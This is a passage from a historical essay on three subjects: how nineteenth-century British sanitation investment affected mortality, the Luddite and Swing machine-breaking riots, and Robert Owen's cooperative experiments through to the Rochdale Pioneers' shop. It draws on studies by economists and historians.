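Snow's evidence that water spread cholera took a long time to gain acceptance. In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames stank so badly that members of Parliament could hardly bear to sit beside it, and they quickly let London's new Board of Works borrow the money for a huge sewer system. Its engineer, Joseph Bazalgette, carried the sewage to outlets well downstream of the city. Fear of miasma thus helped secure the money for works that removed sewage from London's stretch of the river. In 1866 cholera killed more than 5,000 people in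 east London, which the new sewers did not yet serve. Farr, who had by then come round to Snow's view, used the weekly death returns to trace the outbreak to the East London Company's water. London has not had a cholera epidemic since.

Other towns also came into conflict with their neighbours over pollution. In 1858 Charles Adderley, a landowner downstream of Birmingham, won a court order to stop the town from polluting the River Tame. Parliament did not pass a general law against river pollution until 1876, and that law contained many exceptions for towns and manufacturers.

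### Why most towns waited

Chadwick's report led to the Public Health Act of 1848, which let towns outside London set up boards of health that could build sewers and waterworks and borrow against local taxes. A town normally got a board only if a tenth of its ratepayers (local property taxpayers) asked for one. The central government could impose a board where more than 23 people in every 1,000 died each year, but it had little power to make that board build anything. Chadwick annoyed so many local authorities that Parliament removed him from office in 1854.

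Borrowing is the best guide to what towns built, since hardly any could pay for a sewer out of a single year's taxes. Harris and Hinde added up the loans that Parliament and government departments approved for water and other health purposes. In 1900 prices, these came to £0.47 a head in the 1850s, £0.77 in the 1860s, £1.76 in the 1870s and £3.01 in the 1890s. Borrowing rose sharply only in the late 1860s, almost twenty years after the first Act. Parliament offered loans for public works partly to repair the economic damage done when the American Civil War cut off Lancashire's cotton, so the initial push had little to do with health.

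In 1872 and 1875 Parliament turned the powers of 1848 into duties. The Public Health Act of 1875 required urban authorities to provide drainage and make sure people had water, and the government offered cheap loans to help. Many towns were still slow to invest. Chapman (2022) found in *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales* that by 1885 only 40% of towns had outstanding loans for water and 64% for sewers, rising to 55% and 80% by 1903.

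Historians have mostly blamed the ratepayers. Towns had to pay for their own works, largely out of local property taxes, and some had little property to tax. The owner of a row of cheap houses might pay for a sewer while his tenants got most of the benefit, and those tenants had little say in local elections.

Chapman argues that the price of credit mattered too. In 1887 a town near the low end of the range paid 3.5% interest and one near the high end paid 4.7%, a difference of £1,200 a year on a loan of £100,000. Between 1887 and 1903, as interest rates fell across the country, new lending to councils rose from £4 million to £18 million a year, while the average town's tax base grew by only about 40%. Using the accounts of more than 800 councils, Chapman found that cheaper borrowing led towns to invest more, and that infant deaths then fell.

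Parliament made borrowing cheaper in the 1870s and could have done so sooner. Officials then worried about the size of local debts and raised the rates they charged, even as the government's own borrowing costs fell. A government loan could also deter private lenders, who feared that a bankrupt town would repay the government first. So part of the delay after 1875 came from a policy that ministers could have changed without knowing more about disease.

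### How many lives the works saved

In the twentieth century, Thomas McKeown, a professor of social medicine at Birmingham, revived Alison's argument with Chadwick by claiming that better food had done more than sanitation to reduce deaths. He reasoned by elimination. Hinde and Harris (2019), in *Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales*, report that he attributed 44% of the fall in mortality between about 1850 and 1901 to airborne diseases and only 33% to diseases of water and food. McKeown assumed that sewers could not affect airborne diseases, and doctors had few effective treatments for them, so a better diet was the most likely explanation left.

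The historian Simon Szreter replied in 1988 that McKeown had little direct evidence that people were eating better. He thought McKeown had exaggerated the role of tuberculosis, and pointed out that national death rates began to fall clearly in the 1870s, just as councils began borrowing heavily. The effects of diet and sanitation are also hard to separate. *Urban sanitation and the decline of mortality* explains that infections reduce a child's appetite and use up nutrients needed for growth. Clean water can therefore leave a child better nourished on the same meals.

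The timing fits Szreter's case, but much else changed in the 1870s, so economists have compared towns that invested more with towns that invested less. *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline* (Chapman, 2018) used each district's outstanding loans to estimate how much infrastructure it had built. Comparing each district with itself over time, Chapman found that investment explained about 30% of the fall in urban mortality between 1861 and 1900.

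That figure may be too low, because the unhealthiest towns had the most reason to build, which can make investment look useless or even harmful. To address this, Chapman predicted each district's investment from its investment in the previous decade and measured the effect of the predicted part. This raised the estimate to as much as 60%.

The higher figure assumes that earlier investment affected later deaths only through later investment, but a council that built early may also have been better run in other ways that kept people alive. In a 2017 draft of the study, Chapman checked whether investment merely marked out rich or well-run towns. If it did, deaths from violence and childbirth should also have fallen where investment rose, but Chapman found no such link. Before the correction for unhealthy towns, the draft's estimates range from 22% to over 100%, depending mostly on whether they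 account for trends that affected every town.

Harris and Hinde are more cautious. They point out that outstanding debt is a poor measure of infrastructure, because a sewer still works after the town has repaid the loan. They also note that Chapman could not separate spending on water and sewers from spending on things like gas and trams. They looked at 13 districts where deaths from diarrhoea and typhus had fallen especially fast, and compared loans with deaths from a wider group of mostly waterborne diseases. The table shows six of these districts.

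| District | Loans approved per head, 1861–1880 (1900 prices) | Deaths per 1,000 a year, 1861–1870 | Deaths per 1,000 a year, 1881–1890 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | £11.91 | 4.31 | 1.49 | 65% |
| Liverpool | £9.34 | 6.08 | 2.13 | 65% |
| Salford | £6.20 | 3.80 | 1.90 | 50% |
| Leeds | £5.83 | 3.78 | 1.45 | 62% |
| Neath | £1.49 | 2.79 | 0.64 | 77% |
| Walsall | £0.50 | 3.09 | 1.36 | 56% |
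| England and Wales outside London | £2.53 | 1.93 | 0.90 | 53% |

Neath borrowed little and improved most, while Salford borrowed heavily and did slightly worse than the country as a whole. Harris and Hinde conclude that the link between loans and deaths was inconsistent. But we can learn little from these districts about the average effect of investment, because deaths had fallen fast in all of them, which excludes any town that borrowed nothing and stayed unhealthy. Approved loans are also an imperfect measure of investment, since some towns never spent the money and others spent it badly.

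The most careful British study is Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2023), *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*. They added up what towns had spent on building water and sewer systems, counting each separately, rather than using towns' debts, and matched the totals to deaths within the same town boundaries. Between 1845 and 1884, investment in water was associated with lower death rates among infants and children. After 1880 this link was much weaker, but towns with more sewers had lower death rates from all causes. The effect of sewers also depended on how much a town had invested in water, which suggests that the two worked together.

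Piped water and sewers should work better together than alone if excrement reaches people's mouths in several ways. Clean piped water makes drinking safer but does nothing about filth in a yard where children play. Sewers remove the filth but need plenty of water to flush them. Evidence from Germany and Norway supports this. Gallardo Albarrán (2018), in *Sanitary infrastructures and the decline of mortality in Germany, 1877-1913*, found that piped water did only limited good in German cities that had no efficient way to remove waste. In Norway, Oslo and Bergen both improved their water in the 1860s, but only Bergen made a similar effort to remove waste, and its deaths from waterborne disease fell much further.

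Public works cannot explain all of the improvement. Hinde and Harris found that deaths from typhus and typhoid fell at about the same pace in the countryside as in towns, although towns received most of the investment. Registrars did not separate the two diseases until 1869. Their combined death rate fell from 0.88 per 1,000 in the 1860s to 0.38 in the 1870s, but nobody knows how much of the fall was in typhoid, which clean water prevents, and how much was in typhus, which lice spread. Cleaner clothes may therefore explain some of the decline that historians have attributed to sewers.

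American research is another reason for caution. In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated that filtering and chlorinating water explained 74% of the fall in infant mortality in 13 US cities between 1900 and 1936. *Urban sanitation and the decline of mortality* reports that they later conceded the estimate might be too high, and that other economists who re-examined the data argued for a much lower figure. Nobody has yet re-examined Chapman's figures in the same way.

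Even if public works caused only a modest share of the decline in mortality, they saved many lives. Britain's death rate fell by 4 per 1,000, from 22 in 1851 to 18 in 1900, according to Chapman's draft. England and Wales had about 25 million townspeople by 1901. If urban death rates fell by the same amount, and public works were responsible for 30% of the fall, they were preventing about 30,000 deaths a year. If their share was half that, they were preventing 15,000 a year, about five times the number of Southwark and Vauxhall customers killed by foul water in 1854.

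## The case for stopping machines: Luddites and threshing-machine breakers

Waterworks and sewers kept more townspeople alive, but they didn't help workers who lost their trades to machines. Some of these workers tried to stop the machines, most famously the Luddites, textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Most Luddites objected to particular machines, or to particular ways of using them, and not to new technology in general, as the word now implies. Many had first asked Parliament or their employers for help.

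### What the workers asked for

In 1786 cloth workers in Leeds published a petition against scribbling machines, which prepared raw wool for spinning (Modern History Sourcebook, *Leeds Woollen Workers Petition, 1786*). They counted 170 machines south-west of the town. By their account, each machine, running day and night, did the work of twenty men but needed only eight, so it put twelve out of work. Assuming the other sides of town together had about as many machines, they calculated that 4,000 men had lost their jobs.

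Some people had told them to learn another trade. They replied, "Who will maintain our families, whilst we undertake the arduous task", and asked what would happen if another machine had taken the new trade too by the time they had learned it.

Scribbling machines proved tolerable to workers in Yorkshire. Griffin explains in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that scribbling was one of several jobs a clothier's men did there, so they could turn to the others. In the west of England, scribbling was some men's whole trade, and they fought the machine for much longer.

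Woollen workers could also appeal to old laws. Tudor statutes limited the number of looms in one building, required long apprenticeships, and banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the surface of cloth before shearing. Employers increasingly ignored these laws, and workers asked Parliament to enforce them. Many Yorkshire clothiers, who made cloth at home with their families and a few hired men, supported the limit on looms because they feared that factories would turn them into wage workers.

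The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) praised the clothiers' way of life but called their fears of factories "wholly without foundation", at least for the present. Yorkshire's output had grown from 341,000 pieces of cloth in 1792 to 466,000 in 1805, and factories made at most 8,000 of these, or less than 2%. The committee added that Parliament should not stop merchants who wanted to build factories, because everyone had a right to use his capital as he chose.

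The committee was right that machines made only a small share of output in 1805, but that share was poor evidence about a technology that was still improving. The clothiers correctly predicted what would happen over the next fifty years. According to Calderdale Council, Parliament repealed the old laws in 1809 and opened the woollen trade to the free market.

### Four groups with different aims

The Luddite attacks began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-operated frames. The frame was about two centuries old, and the knitters did not want to abolish it. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes their two main complaints. Hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, were using wide frames to make cheap cloth to be cut up and sewn into poor stockings, instead of having each stocking knitted in one piece. They were also employing people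 who had not finished an apprenticeship, and both practices drove down pay.

In February 1811 some knitters removed wires from the frames they objected to, which disabled the machines without damaging them. Griffin recounts that they left the wires in churches, to be returned when the hosiers behaved better. The hosiers did not give way, and on 11 March knitters smashed about 60 frames in the village of Arnold. Two weeks later a public meeting condemned the attacks but agreed to restore the old rates of pay. The attacks mostly stopped until the autumn, when trade got worse. In November a crowd destroyed every wide frame in a hosier's house at Bulwell and left the ordinary frames alone.

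Two documents in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* give different impressions of how carefully the knitters chose their targets. A magistrate reported in February 1812 that their main motive was resentment of hosiers who underpaid, and that when one of the knitters took some cloth during a raid, someone sent it back the next day. But in January armed men had broken five frames in George Ball's workshop at Lenton, even though Ball's workers certified that they were earning the full price.

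The croppers of Yorkshire had a simpler aim, which was to get rid of the shearing frame. They finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with shears that weighed 40 pounds or more, and they were well paid for it. The frame did the same job with less skilled labour. In early 1812 the croppers attacked small workshops around Huddersfield and Leeds, where many owners dismantled their own frames to avoid being attacked. Large mills were harder targets, and at Rawfolds Mill in April the defenders shot two attackers dead. Some of the croppers then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

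In Lancashire and Cheshire, Luddites targeted power looms, which stood in large factories that only a large crowd could attack. Luddism there was hard to separate from anger about food. In April 1812 a crowd rioted over food in Macclesfield, and the next day many of the same people broke into a steam-powered factory at Edgeley and smashed its looms. Other weavers thought this was a mistake. In 1808, after Parliament rejected a minimum wage, weavers in Royton had blamed their poverty on the war with France and promised never to support anything illegal.

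Farm labourers broke threshing machines in East Anglia in 1816 and 1822, and across much of southern and eastern England in 1830. Caprettini and Voth (2020) report in *Rage against the Machines* that threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. With a horse-powered machine, each worker could thresh five times as much. In August 1830 men in the Elham Valley in Kent warned farmers to stop using the machines and destroyed those of farmers who refused. Letters signed "Swing" soon spread the threat. One warned a High Wycombe farmer that if his machines were not "destroyed by you directly we shall commence our labour" (The National Archives, *A letter to Mr Biddle, farmer, High Wycombe*).

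The Swing rioters also wanted higher wages, more poor relief and sometimes lower tithes, the payments farmers made to the church. In some districts farmers had used threshing machines for decades, so the machines' novelty cannot explain the attacks. Labourers had become poorer, and other work had become scarcer.

| Group | Main target | What they wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire knitters, 1811–12 | Wide frames and underpaying hosiers | Customary pay and trained workers | Some pay rises, mostly short-lived |
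| Yorkshire croppers, 1812 | Shearing frames | No shearing frames | A brief halt in small workshops |
| Lancashire and Cheshire weavers, 1812 | Power looms | Better pay and cheaper food | Little that lasted |
| Swing labourers, 1830 | Threshing machines | Winter work, higher wages, more relief | Brief wage rises and about ten years with few machines |

Binfield attributes the end of Luddism partly to concessions on pay and the use of machines, but also to soldiers and spies, cheaper food, and the repeal of trade restrictions that had closed foreign markets. Some of the relief workers got in 1812 would therefore have come without machine-breaking.

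### The government's response

Hobsbawm (1952) points out in *The machine breakers* that the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal and Spain in 1808. In March 1812 Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which raised the maximum penalty for breaking a stocking or lace frame from fourteen years' transportation to death. Knitters usually worked at home on rented frames, so the act also made it a crime for them not to report a broken frame to its owner within 24 hours and to a magistrate within 48.

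One MP objected, according to Hansard, that the law might take men's lives "without at all restraining their offences". Witnesses had been unwilling to come forward when the penalty was transportation, and were unlikely to be more willing when a neighbour could be hanged. Lord Byron also opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, reprinted in History of Information's *Lord Byron Defends the Luddites in his Maiden Speech*. Parliament seems to have had doubts too, because it gave the act less than two years to run. In 1813 it replaced the death penalty with transportation for between seven years and life.

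The act covered only hosiery and lace, not shearing frames or power looms, so prosecutors in Yorkshire used other laws. After trials at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men for the murder of Horsfall, the attack on Rawfolds and a series of robberies.

Magistrates in Kent sentenced the first Swing rioters to only four days in gaol, and labourers elsewhere took this leniency as a sign that they were in the right. The government then set up special courts. Across all the Swing cases, Griffin gives totals of 19 executions, 505 people transported to Australia and 644 imprisoned. Rioters had attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, so the courts transported almost one person for every machine, although many of the convictions were for other offences.

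### Bargaining or doomed resistance?

Historians used to treat machine-breaking as a futile fight against progress. Hobsbawm quotes a respected work of 1950 that called Luddism a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie", meaning a peasants' revolt. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky wrote in Project Syndicate (2014) that "the machines won", though he was more sympathetic.

Hobsbawm argued that much machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot". Workers without a union, a strike fund or a legal right to strike could still threaten an employer's property. In Nottinghamshire, knitters were scattered across dozens of villages, and a hosier who owned the frames could find someone else to work them. Breaking the frames stopped production and made strike-breaking impossible. The tactic had worked before. Miners in the north-east won a large pay rise after burning pithead machinery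 in the 1740s, and in 1765 they won the freedom to change employers at the end of their annual contracts.

This explains the knitters well but the croppers badly. Knitters could accept a frame if the pay was right, but croppers had little to bargain over because the shearing frame was meant to replace them.

Nuvolari (2002), in *The 'machine breakers' and the industrial revolution*, reassesses both readings and places the riots in a wider conflict over how industry should be organised. An example in Hobsbawm's essay fits this view. Between 1778 and 1780, rioters in Lancashire spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles, which fitted in a cottage, and destroyed larger ones, which needed a factory. They accepted mechanical spinning but wanted to keep doing it at home.

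Hobsbawm also thought that most of the public sympathised with machine-breakers. He noted that nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on a single Luddite, but people may have kept quiet out of fear. A notice of December 1811, printed in The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, threatened informers with death. There is stronger evidence of sympathy from 1830. An official in Wiltshire reported that farmers were putting their threshing machines outside for the crowds to destroy, and so many magistrates advised farmers to give up the machines that the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, had to tell the magistrates to stop.

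### Did threshing machines cause the Swing riots?

There was also a bad harvest in 1830, and news of revolution in France, so the riots might have happened without any machines. Caprettini and Voth tested this by comparing 9,674 parishes. They found about 600 threshing machines by searching advertisements in 118,758 issues of regional newspapers and official surveys of farming, and compared their locations with those of about 3,000 riots between 1830 and 1832. Unrest broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others.

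That comparison could be wrong in either direction. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying a machine. Also, most machines were never advertised in a newspaper. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had an advertisement for one.

Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes where all the soil was heavy had about half as many machines as parishes where none was. If soil affected rioting only through the machines, the difference in riots between heavy and light soils was due to the machines. The assumption is plausible, because before 1830 parishes with heavy soil had been no calmer than the rest. They also had similar population densities, mixes of jobs and spending on poor relief.

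By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.4 extra riots. When Caprettini and Voth simply related riots to machines and allowed for other differences between parishes, the estimate was about 0.4. The figure of 6.4 cannot hold for every machine, because 600 machines would then have caused about 3,800 riots, more than took place. But its margin of error runs from about 3 to more than 9, and even at the bottom of that range, machines would have caused most of the unrest. At 0.4 they would have caused less than a tenth of it, but that estimate is almost certainly too low because so many machines are missing from the data. Threshing machines were clearly an important cause of the riots, but how important is still uncertain.

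The study also suggests that access to other work or to common land might have prevented some of the violence. In parishes close to a manufacturing town, where labourers could look for other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in parishes further away. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land, on which labourers had once kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as tentative because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes.

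### Did breaking machines slow their adoption?

Machine-breaking had its longest effect on threshing. Griffin reports that in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s. Hobsbawm thought that the farm labourers, the most helpless of all the machine-breakers, had been the most effective. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting lagged for decades in areas that had rioted. Caprettini and Voth left this finding out of their 2020 article, so it deserves less weight than their others.

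Farmers had weak reasons to replace a broken threshing machine. The journalist William Cobbett argued in 1831 that the machines were barely profitable, and a farmer who dismissed his hand threshers had to help support them through the local poor-relief tax. Barns and haystacks were also easy to burn, and several farmers who bought new machines lost property to arson. Small farmers who could not afford a machine were glad to see a richer neighbour lose his, and in 1822 one of them, a Norfolk farmer called Goose, had bribed labourers to break one. The riots may therefore have stopped a machine that was already barely worth having.

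Resistance to shearing frames had more mixed results. In Wiltshire, shearmen burned mills, barns and haystacks in 1802, and most clothiers then put off buying the frames for years. In an 1816 petition, workers in Trowbridge said that the town had had none during the war but that the number was now "Increasing Every Day". So the Wiltshire men may have gained more than ten years. The Yorkshire croppers gained much less. According to Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers*, few of them could find work in the woollen industry by the 1820s. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* explains that the woollen trade, unlike cotton, could not expand enough to employ the men whom machines replaced.

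Attacks on power looms hardly slowed their spread. In April 1826 crowds in Lancashire destroyed about 1,000 looms in three days. Contemporary estimates put the number in Britain at 14,000 in 1820, 55,000 in 1829 and 100,000 in 1833, so the rioters broke at most 7% of the total, and owners soon installed many times that number. The burning of Grimshaw's factory in Manchester in the early 1790s may have deterred other buyers for longer, but the looms of that time worked badly anyway. Once power looms were clearly profitable, mill owners had good reason to replace broken ones and could call on soldiers to guard them.

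### Did delay help anyone?

Delaying the machines helped the labourers who kept their work. A landowner near Canterbury said that in his parish, which had no threshing machines, at least fifteen men could find work threshing until May. Keeping machines out of such a parish for ten years would have given fifteen families ten winters of wages. That might have carried a 55-year-old labourer to the end of his working life, but it would only have postponed the problem for a 20-year-old, who would also have suffered terribly if he was among those transported for breaking machines.

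What people do during the delay matters as much as its length. Ten extra years can spare workers in a declining trade much of the misery if the older ones stay and the young learn something else. But a trade that looks safe attracts newcomers. Hand-loom weaving kept gaining workers while its pay collapsed, and if rioters had held back the power loom for longer, even more families might have come to depend on it.

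Delaying machines in one place can also move the work elsewhere. Hobsbawm mentions a belief that fear of the Norwich weavers kept machines out of their city. Griffin describes how, by 1816, competition from Yorkshire's machines had put most of the cloth workers of Essex and East Anglia out of work, even though the machines had not been adopted there. Threshing was different because it had to be done near the fields, and the Corn Laws gave English farmers some protection from foreign grain.

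The alternative was to allow the machines and support the people they harmed. Voth recommended this to the American Economic Association, arguing that a good welfare system lets a society become more productive without its losers suffering too much. Such support would also have answered the question that the Leeds workers asked in 1786. On their figures, a scribbling machine saved the wages of twelve men. Once the machine was paid for, some of that money should have been left to support the twelve families while the men learned another trade. Competition would soon have passed much of the saving on to cloth buyers, so Parliament would probably have had to raise the money through a tax.

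One opponent of the Luddites unintentionally made a case for compensating them. In a Manchester handbill of 1812, a writer calling himself "An Old Weaver" compared them to ferrymen who rioted because a new bridge over the Thames had saved thousands of travellers time and money. Since nearly everyone gained, he asked, "what right have those few to complain?" But if so many people gained, they could easily have compensated the few who lost. When Westminster Bridge replaced a horse ferry in 1750, the Archbishop of Canterbury received compensation because he owned the ferry rights. In 1833, when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire, it voted £20 million for slave owners. Parliament accepted that people should be paid for losing property, even property in human beings, but it did not regard a cropper's skill as property.

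Compensation would have had problems too. Officials would have struggled to tell men who had lost their work to a machine from men who had lost it to the war. The Nottingham magistrate thought that in many places a fifth of the knitters had been unemployed before the trouble started. A single payment would not have helped a man whose second trade also disappeared, as the Leeds workers feared. Money also could not have given a Yorkshire clothier back his independence, which was what he most wanted to keep.

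Even so, supporting displaced workers would have helped whether machines spread quickly or slowly, and nobody would have had to die for it. But only Parliament could arrange that support, and labourers had no vote, whereas they could break machines themselves. The riots did frighten some landowners into helping, and from late 1830 many began letting small plots on which labourers could grow food. Parliament responded four years after the Swing riots with the New Poor Law and its workhouses.

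## The case for common ownership: Owen's villages and cooperative shops

According to the Leeds cloth workers, a scribbling machine let eight men do the work of twenty. If the twenty had owned the machine, they could all have stayed in work and prepared the same amount of wool, each working two-fifths of their former hours. This is the core of the case for cooperatives, which are enterprises owned and governed by their workers, customers or suppliers. Cooperators thought machines made workers poor only because other people owned the machines. Under common ownership, the gains would reach ordinary people without a riot or an act of Parliament.

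As other workshops bought machines, competition would have pushed down the price of scribbling, and the twenty men would have had to work longer to earn the same. They would still have been better off than the twelve who lost their jobs. The harder problem would have been finding the money for the machine.

### Owen's forecast

Owen, the cooperators' first leader, was a rich mill owner. In his 1815 *Observations on the Effect of the Manufacturing System*, he warned that politicians saw manufacturing only as a source of wealth and had ignored what it did to people. Children went into the mills at seven or eight and grew up knowing only work and the pub. Workers moved from master to master until nothing but wages connected them to their employers. Unless Parliament stepped in, he wrote, the country would sooner or later face "a formidable and perhaps inextricable state of danger".

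Owen thought it highly probable that British exports had peaked, but cotton exports grew for decades afterwards. He correctly predicted that Parliament would have to repeal the Corn Laws, though it took 31 years. He also doubted that a mill running 14 or 15 hours a day made cloth more cheaply than one running 12, and later experience supported him against Senior. His main proposal, a law limiting hours and keeping young children out of mills, did not depend on his view of exports. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1819.

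### What New Lanark showed

Owen took over the cotton mills at New Lanark, on the River Clyde in Scotland, in January 1800. About 2,000 people lived there, including 500 children from poorhouses and charities. According to Undiscovered Scotland, he at first lengthened the working day from 13 to 14 hours and dismissed anyone found drunk three times. When an American embargo cut off the cotton supply and the mills stood idle for four months, he won the workers over by paying them full wages, at a cost of more than £7,000.

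The Peel Web's *Robert Owen and New Lanark* gives the later working day at New Lanark as 12 hours, including an hour and a half for meals. Parliament did not make the resulting ten and a half hours of work the normal day in textile mills until 1850. Owen stopped employing children under ten, improved the houses and water supply, and in 1816 opened a school that took children from the age of three. Teachers were forbidden to beat them, and lessons included singing, dancing and geography from huge unlabelled maps.

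Owen also watched his workers closely. A small block of wood with four coloured sides hung beside each worker, and every day a supervisor turned it to show how that person had behaved the day before, from black for bad to white for excellent. The Open University's *Robert Owen and New Lanark* notes that many people criticised this supervision, and asks whether what Owen called happiness was really docility.

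The mills made a lot of money. Barricades' *Robert Owen and New Lanark* reports that profits nearly doubled between 1799 and 1818. In the autobiography he published in his eighties, Owen recalled a steeper rise, from £60,000 in ten years under his first partnership to £160,000 in four under his second, after paying 5% on capital. J. F. C. Harrison, in an essay in Pollard and Salt's *Robert Owen, Prophet of the Poor* (1971), advises caution with the autobiography. Even if Owen's figures are right, the school cannot explain them, because it opened after the second partnership had ended.

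Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles During the Industrial Revolution* examined the accounts of three successful cotton firms and found no sign of exceptional profits after the 1780s. New Lanark, however, had several advantages. Its previous owner, Owen's father-in-law David Dale, had run it well, and Grace's Guide records that he sold the mills to Owen's partnership for £60,000, payable over twenty years. Owen installed new machinery in 1803 and 1804. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* attributes the mills' success to Owen's talent for business, whereas Owen took it as proof of his theories.

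The village's isolation also helped. Owen was landlord and shopkeeper as well as employer, and the profits of his shop paid for the school. In evidence to Parliament in 1816, quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, he said that people would work in the village for much lower wages, and that one man who had left 18 shillings a week for 21 in Glasgow was glad to come back for 14. He also admitted that similar schools had failed in Manchester. Parents there wanted the wages and nearby factories would hire children at a younger age, so a generous owner in a town could not keep them in school.

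Two sets of partners objected to Owen's spending on welfare. In 1813 he found a third set, including Jeremy Bentham, who agreed to limit their return to 5% a year and spend the remaining profit on education and the workers' welfare. Few mill owners could have raised money on those terms. New Lanark is good evidence that a capable employer could treat people better and still make a profit, but we can learn little from it about common ownership, because the workers never owned any of it.

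### New Harmony

Owen wanted to go much further. From 1817 he proposed villages of roughly 500 to 2,500 people who would farm and manufacture together and share the results. In an 1820 report, which appears in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *The Intellectual Foundations of Political Economy*, he argued that well-directed labour produces far more than it costs to keep a labourer in comfort. He concluded that the unemployed could support themselves if they were given land and tools.

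In 1825 Owen bought a village in Indiana, with its houses, workshops and fields, and renamed it New Harmony. He invited almost anyone to join, and some 800 people soon did, but he was away for most of the first year. Too few of the settlers knew how to farm or run the workshops, and those who worked hard got little more than the rest. The settlers rewrote the constitution several times, split into rival communities and gave up in 1827, by which time Owen had lost most of his fortune.

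Common ownership cannot have been the whole problem. The German religious sect that sold Owen the village had held its property in common there for ten years and prospered. Its members shared a strict faith, had long experience of working together and obeyed their leader. Owen thought he could do without these because good surroundings would produce good character. Even if two years was too short a time to change adults, as he might have replied, his plan had to survive for the generation it needed to work.

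### Paying by the hour

Owen meant his next scheme to let poor craftsmen trade without money or shopkeepers. At the National Equitable Labour Exchange, which opened in London in 1832, a shoemaker could hand in a pair of shoes and receive a note for the hours he had spent on them, at sixpence an hour. He could exchange the note for anything else in the building valued at the same number of hours.

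The trouble was that the exchange priced goods by the hours spent making them. Suppose a skilled man makes a kettle in four hours, a slow one spends ten hours on a fire-screen, and a shop would sell either for three shillings. At sixpence an hour, the exchange charges two shillings for the kettle and five for the fire-screen. Customers buy all the kettles, the kettle maker starts selling to shops instead, and the fire-screens go unsold.

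This is more or less what happened. In *History of Co-operation*, George Jacob Holyoake, a follower of Owen, describes people depositing chimney ornaments and leaving with good hats and bacon. Shopkeepers sent in stock they could not sell, exchanged it for notes and took the best goods before the public arrived. A branch that opened in Birmingham in July 1833 took in 18,000 hours' worth of goods on its first day and gave out 900. Withdrawals there never exceeded half of deposits. At a branch in south London, people brought in £32,000 worth of goods and took out £16,000 worth.

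Holyoake blamed the exchange's failure on disloyal supporters and a greedy landlord, who sent 64 men to seize the London building in January 1833. The exchange was still busy on its last day there, with 6,915 hours deposited and 5,850 withdrawn, which supports his view, though people who feared it was about to close had good reason to spend their notes. It moved, then closed in 1834, and Owen had to cover a deficit of £2,500, according to the International Institute of Social History's *Work Hours on a Voucher*. Holyoake thought expert valuers could have saved the exchanges by pricing goods at what they would sell for outside. That would have stopped the dumping, but it would have turned labour notes into ordinary money that hardly anyone accepted.

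Owen's attempt to unite the trade unions failed in the same year. The Grand National Consolidated Trades Union, founded in February 1834, wanted workers in every trade to eventually run their own industries. Supporters claimed it had half a million members, but only about 16,000 seem to have paid subscriptions. Employers locked out workers who refused to renounce the union, and supporting these workers soon emptied its funds. In March a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation for taking a secret oath, which frightened other workers away. Owen disliked strikes and quarrelled with the union's more militant leaders, and by the end of the summer the union had collapsed.

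### The Rochdale shop

The most successful cooperative of the period began with a failed strike. In late 1843 the flannel weavers of Rochdale, near Manchester, asked for higher pay. Some employers agreed and others refused, and more weavers went on strike than their workmates could support by paying twopence a week each. Afterwards some of them kept collecting the weekly twopence. *History of the Rochdale Equitable Pioneers*, also by Holyoake, recounts how they debated whether to put their hopes in giving up drink, winning the vote or cooperation, and chose to open a shop.

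Their aims were as grand as Owen's. They planned to build houses, employ members in their own factories, buy farmland and finally set up a self-supporting colony. But they started with £28, and after paying for fittings they had about £15 left for flour, butter, sugar and oatmeal. They opened their shop on the evening of 21 December 1844.

Their rules avoided many of the problems that had ruined earlier schemes. The shop sold only for cash, partly because the founders thought credit was immoral and partly because a few unpaid bills could have put them out of business. It promised pure goods and honest weight when grocers often mixed cheap powders into flour and tea. Goods had ordinary money prices, so nobody could profit by leaving the shop with unwanted fire-screens. Each member had one vote regardless of how much they had invested, according to FAO's *The Rochdale Principles and Practices*.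 Women could join and vote on the same terms as men, 74 years before any woman could vote in parliamentary elections.

The shop's cleverest rule was the dividend, which shared profit among members in proportion to what they had bought, after capital had received a fixed rate of interest. According to Cooperative Grocer's *Co-op Principles Then and Now (Parts 1 and 2)*, the shop had 74 member households, £181 of capital, £710 of sales and a surplus of £22 after its first full year. If the whole surplus was shared out, the dividend was £22 ÷ £710, or about 7½ old pence for each pound spent. The table compares what two invented households would receive under this rule and in an ordinary company, which pays by shares.

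| Household | Shares held | Spent in the year | Dividend by purchases | Dividend by shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large family with few savings | £1 | £20 | 12s 5d | 2s 5d |
| Small household with more savings | £4 | £5 | 3s 1d | 9s 9d |

A poor family could therefore gain more than a richer one, and everyone had a reason to shop there. At first many members shopped elsewhere because the goods were sometimes expensive or of poor quality. The secretary, James Daly, proposed expelling them. Charles Howarth, another founder, said he would rather give up cooperation than freedom, and Daly withdrew the motion.

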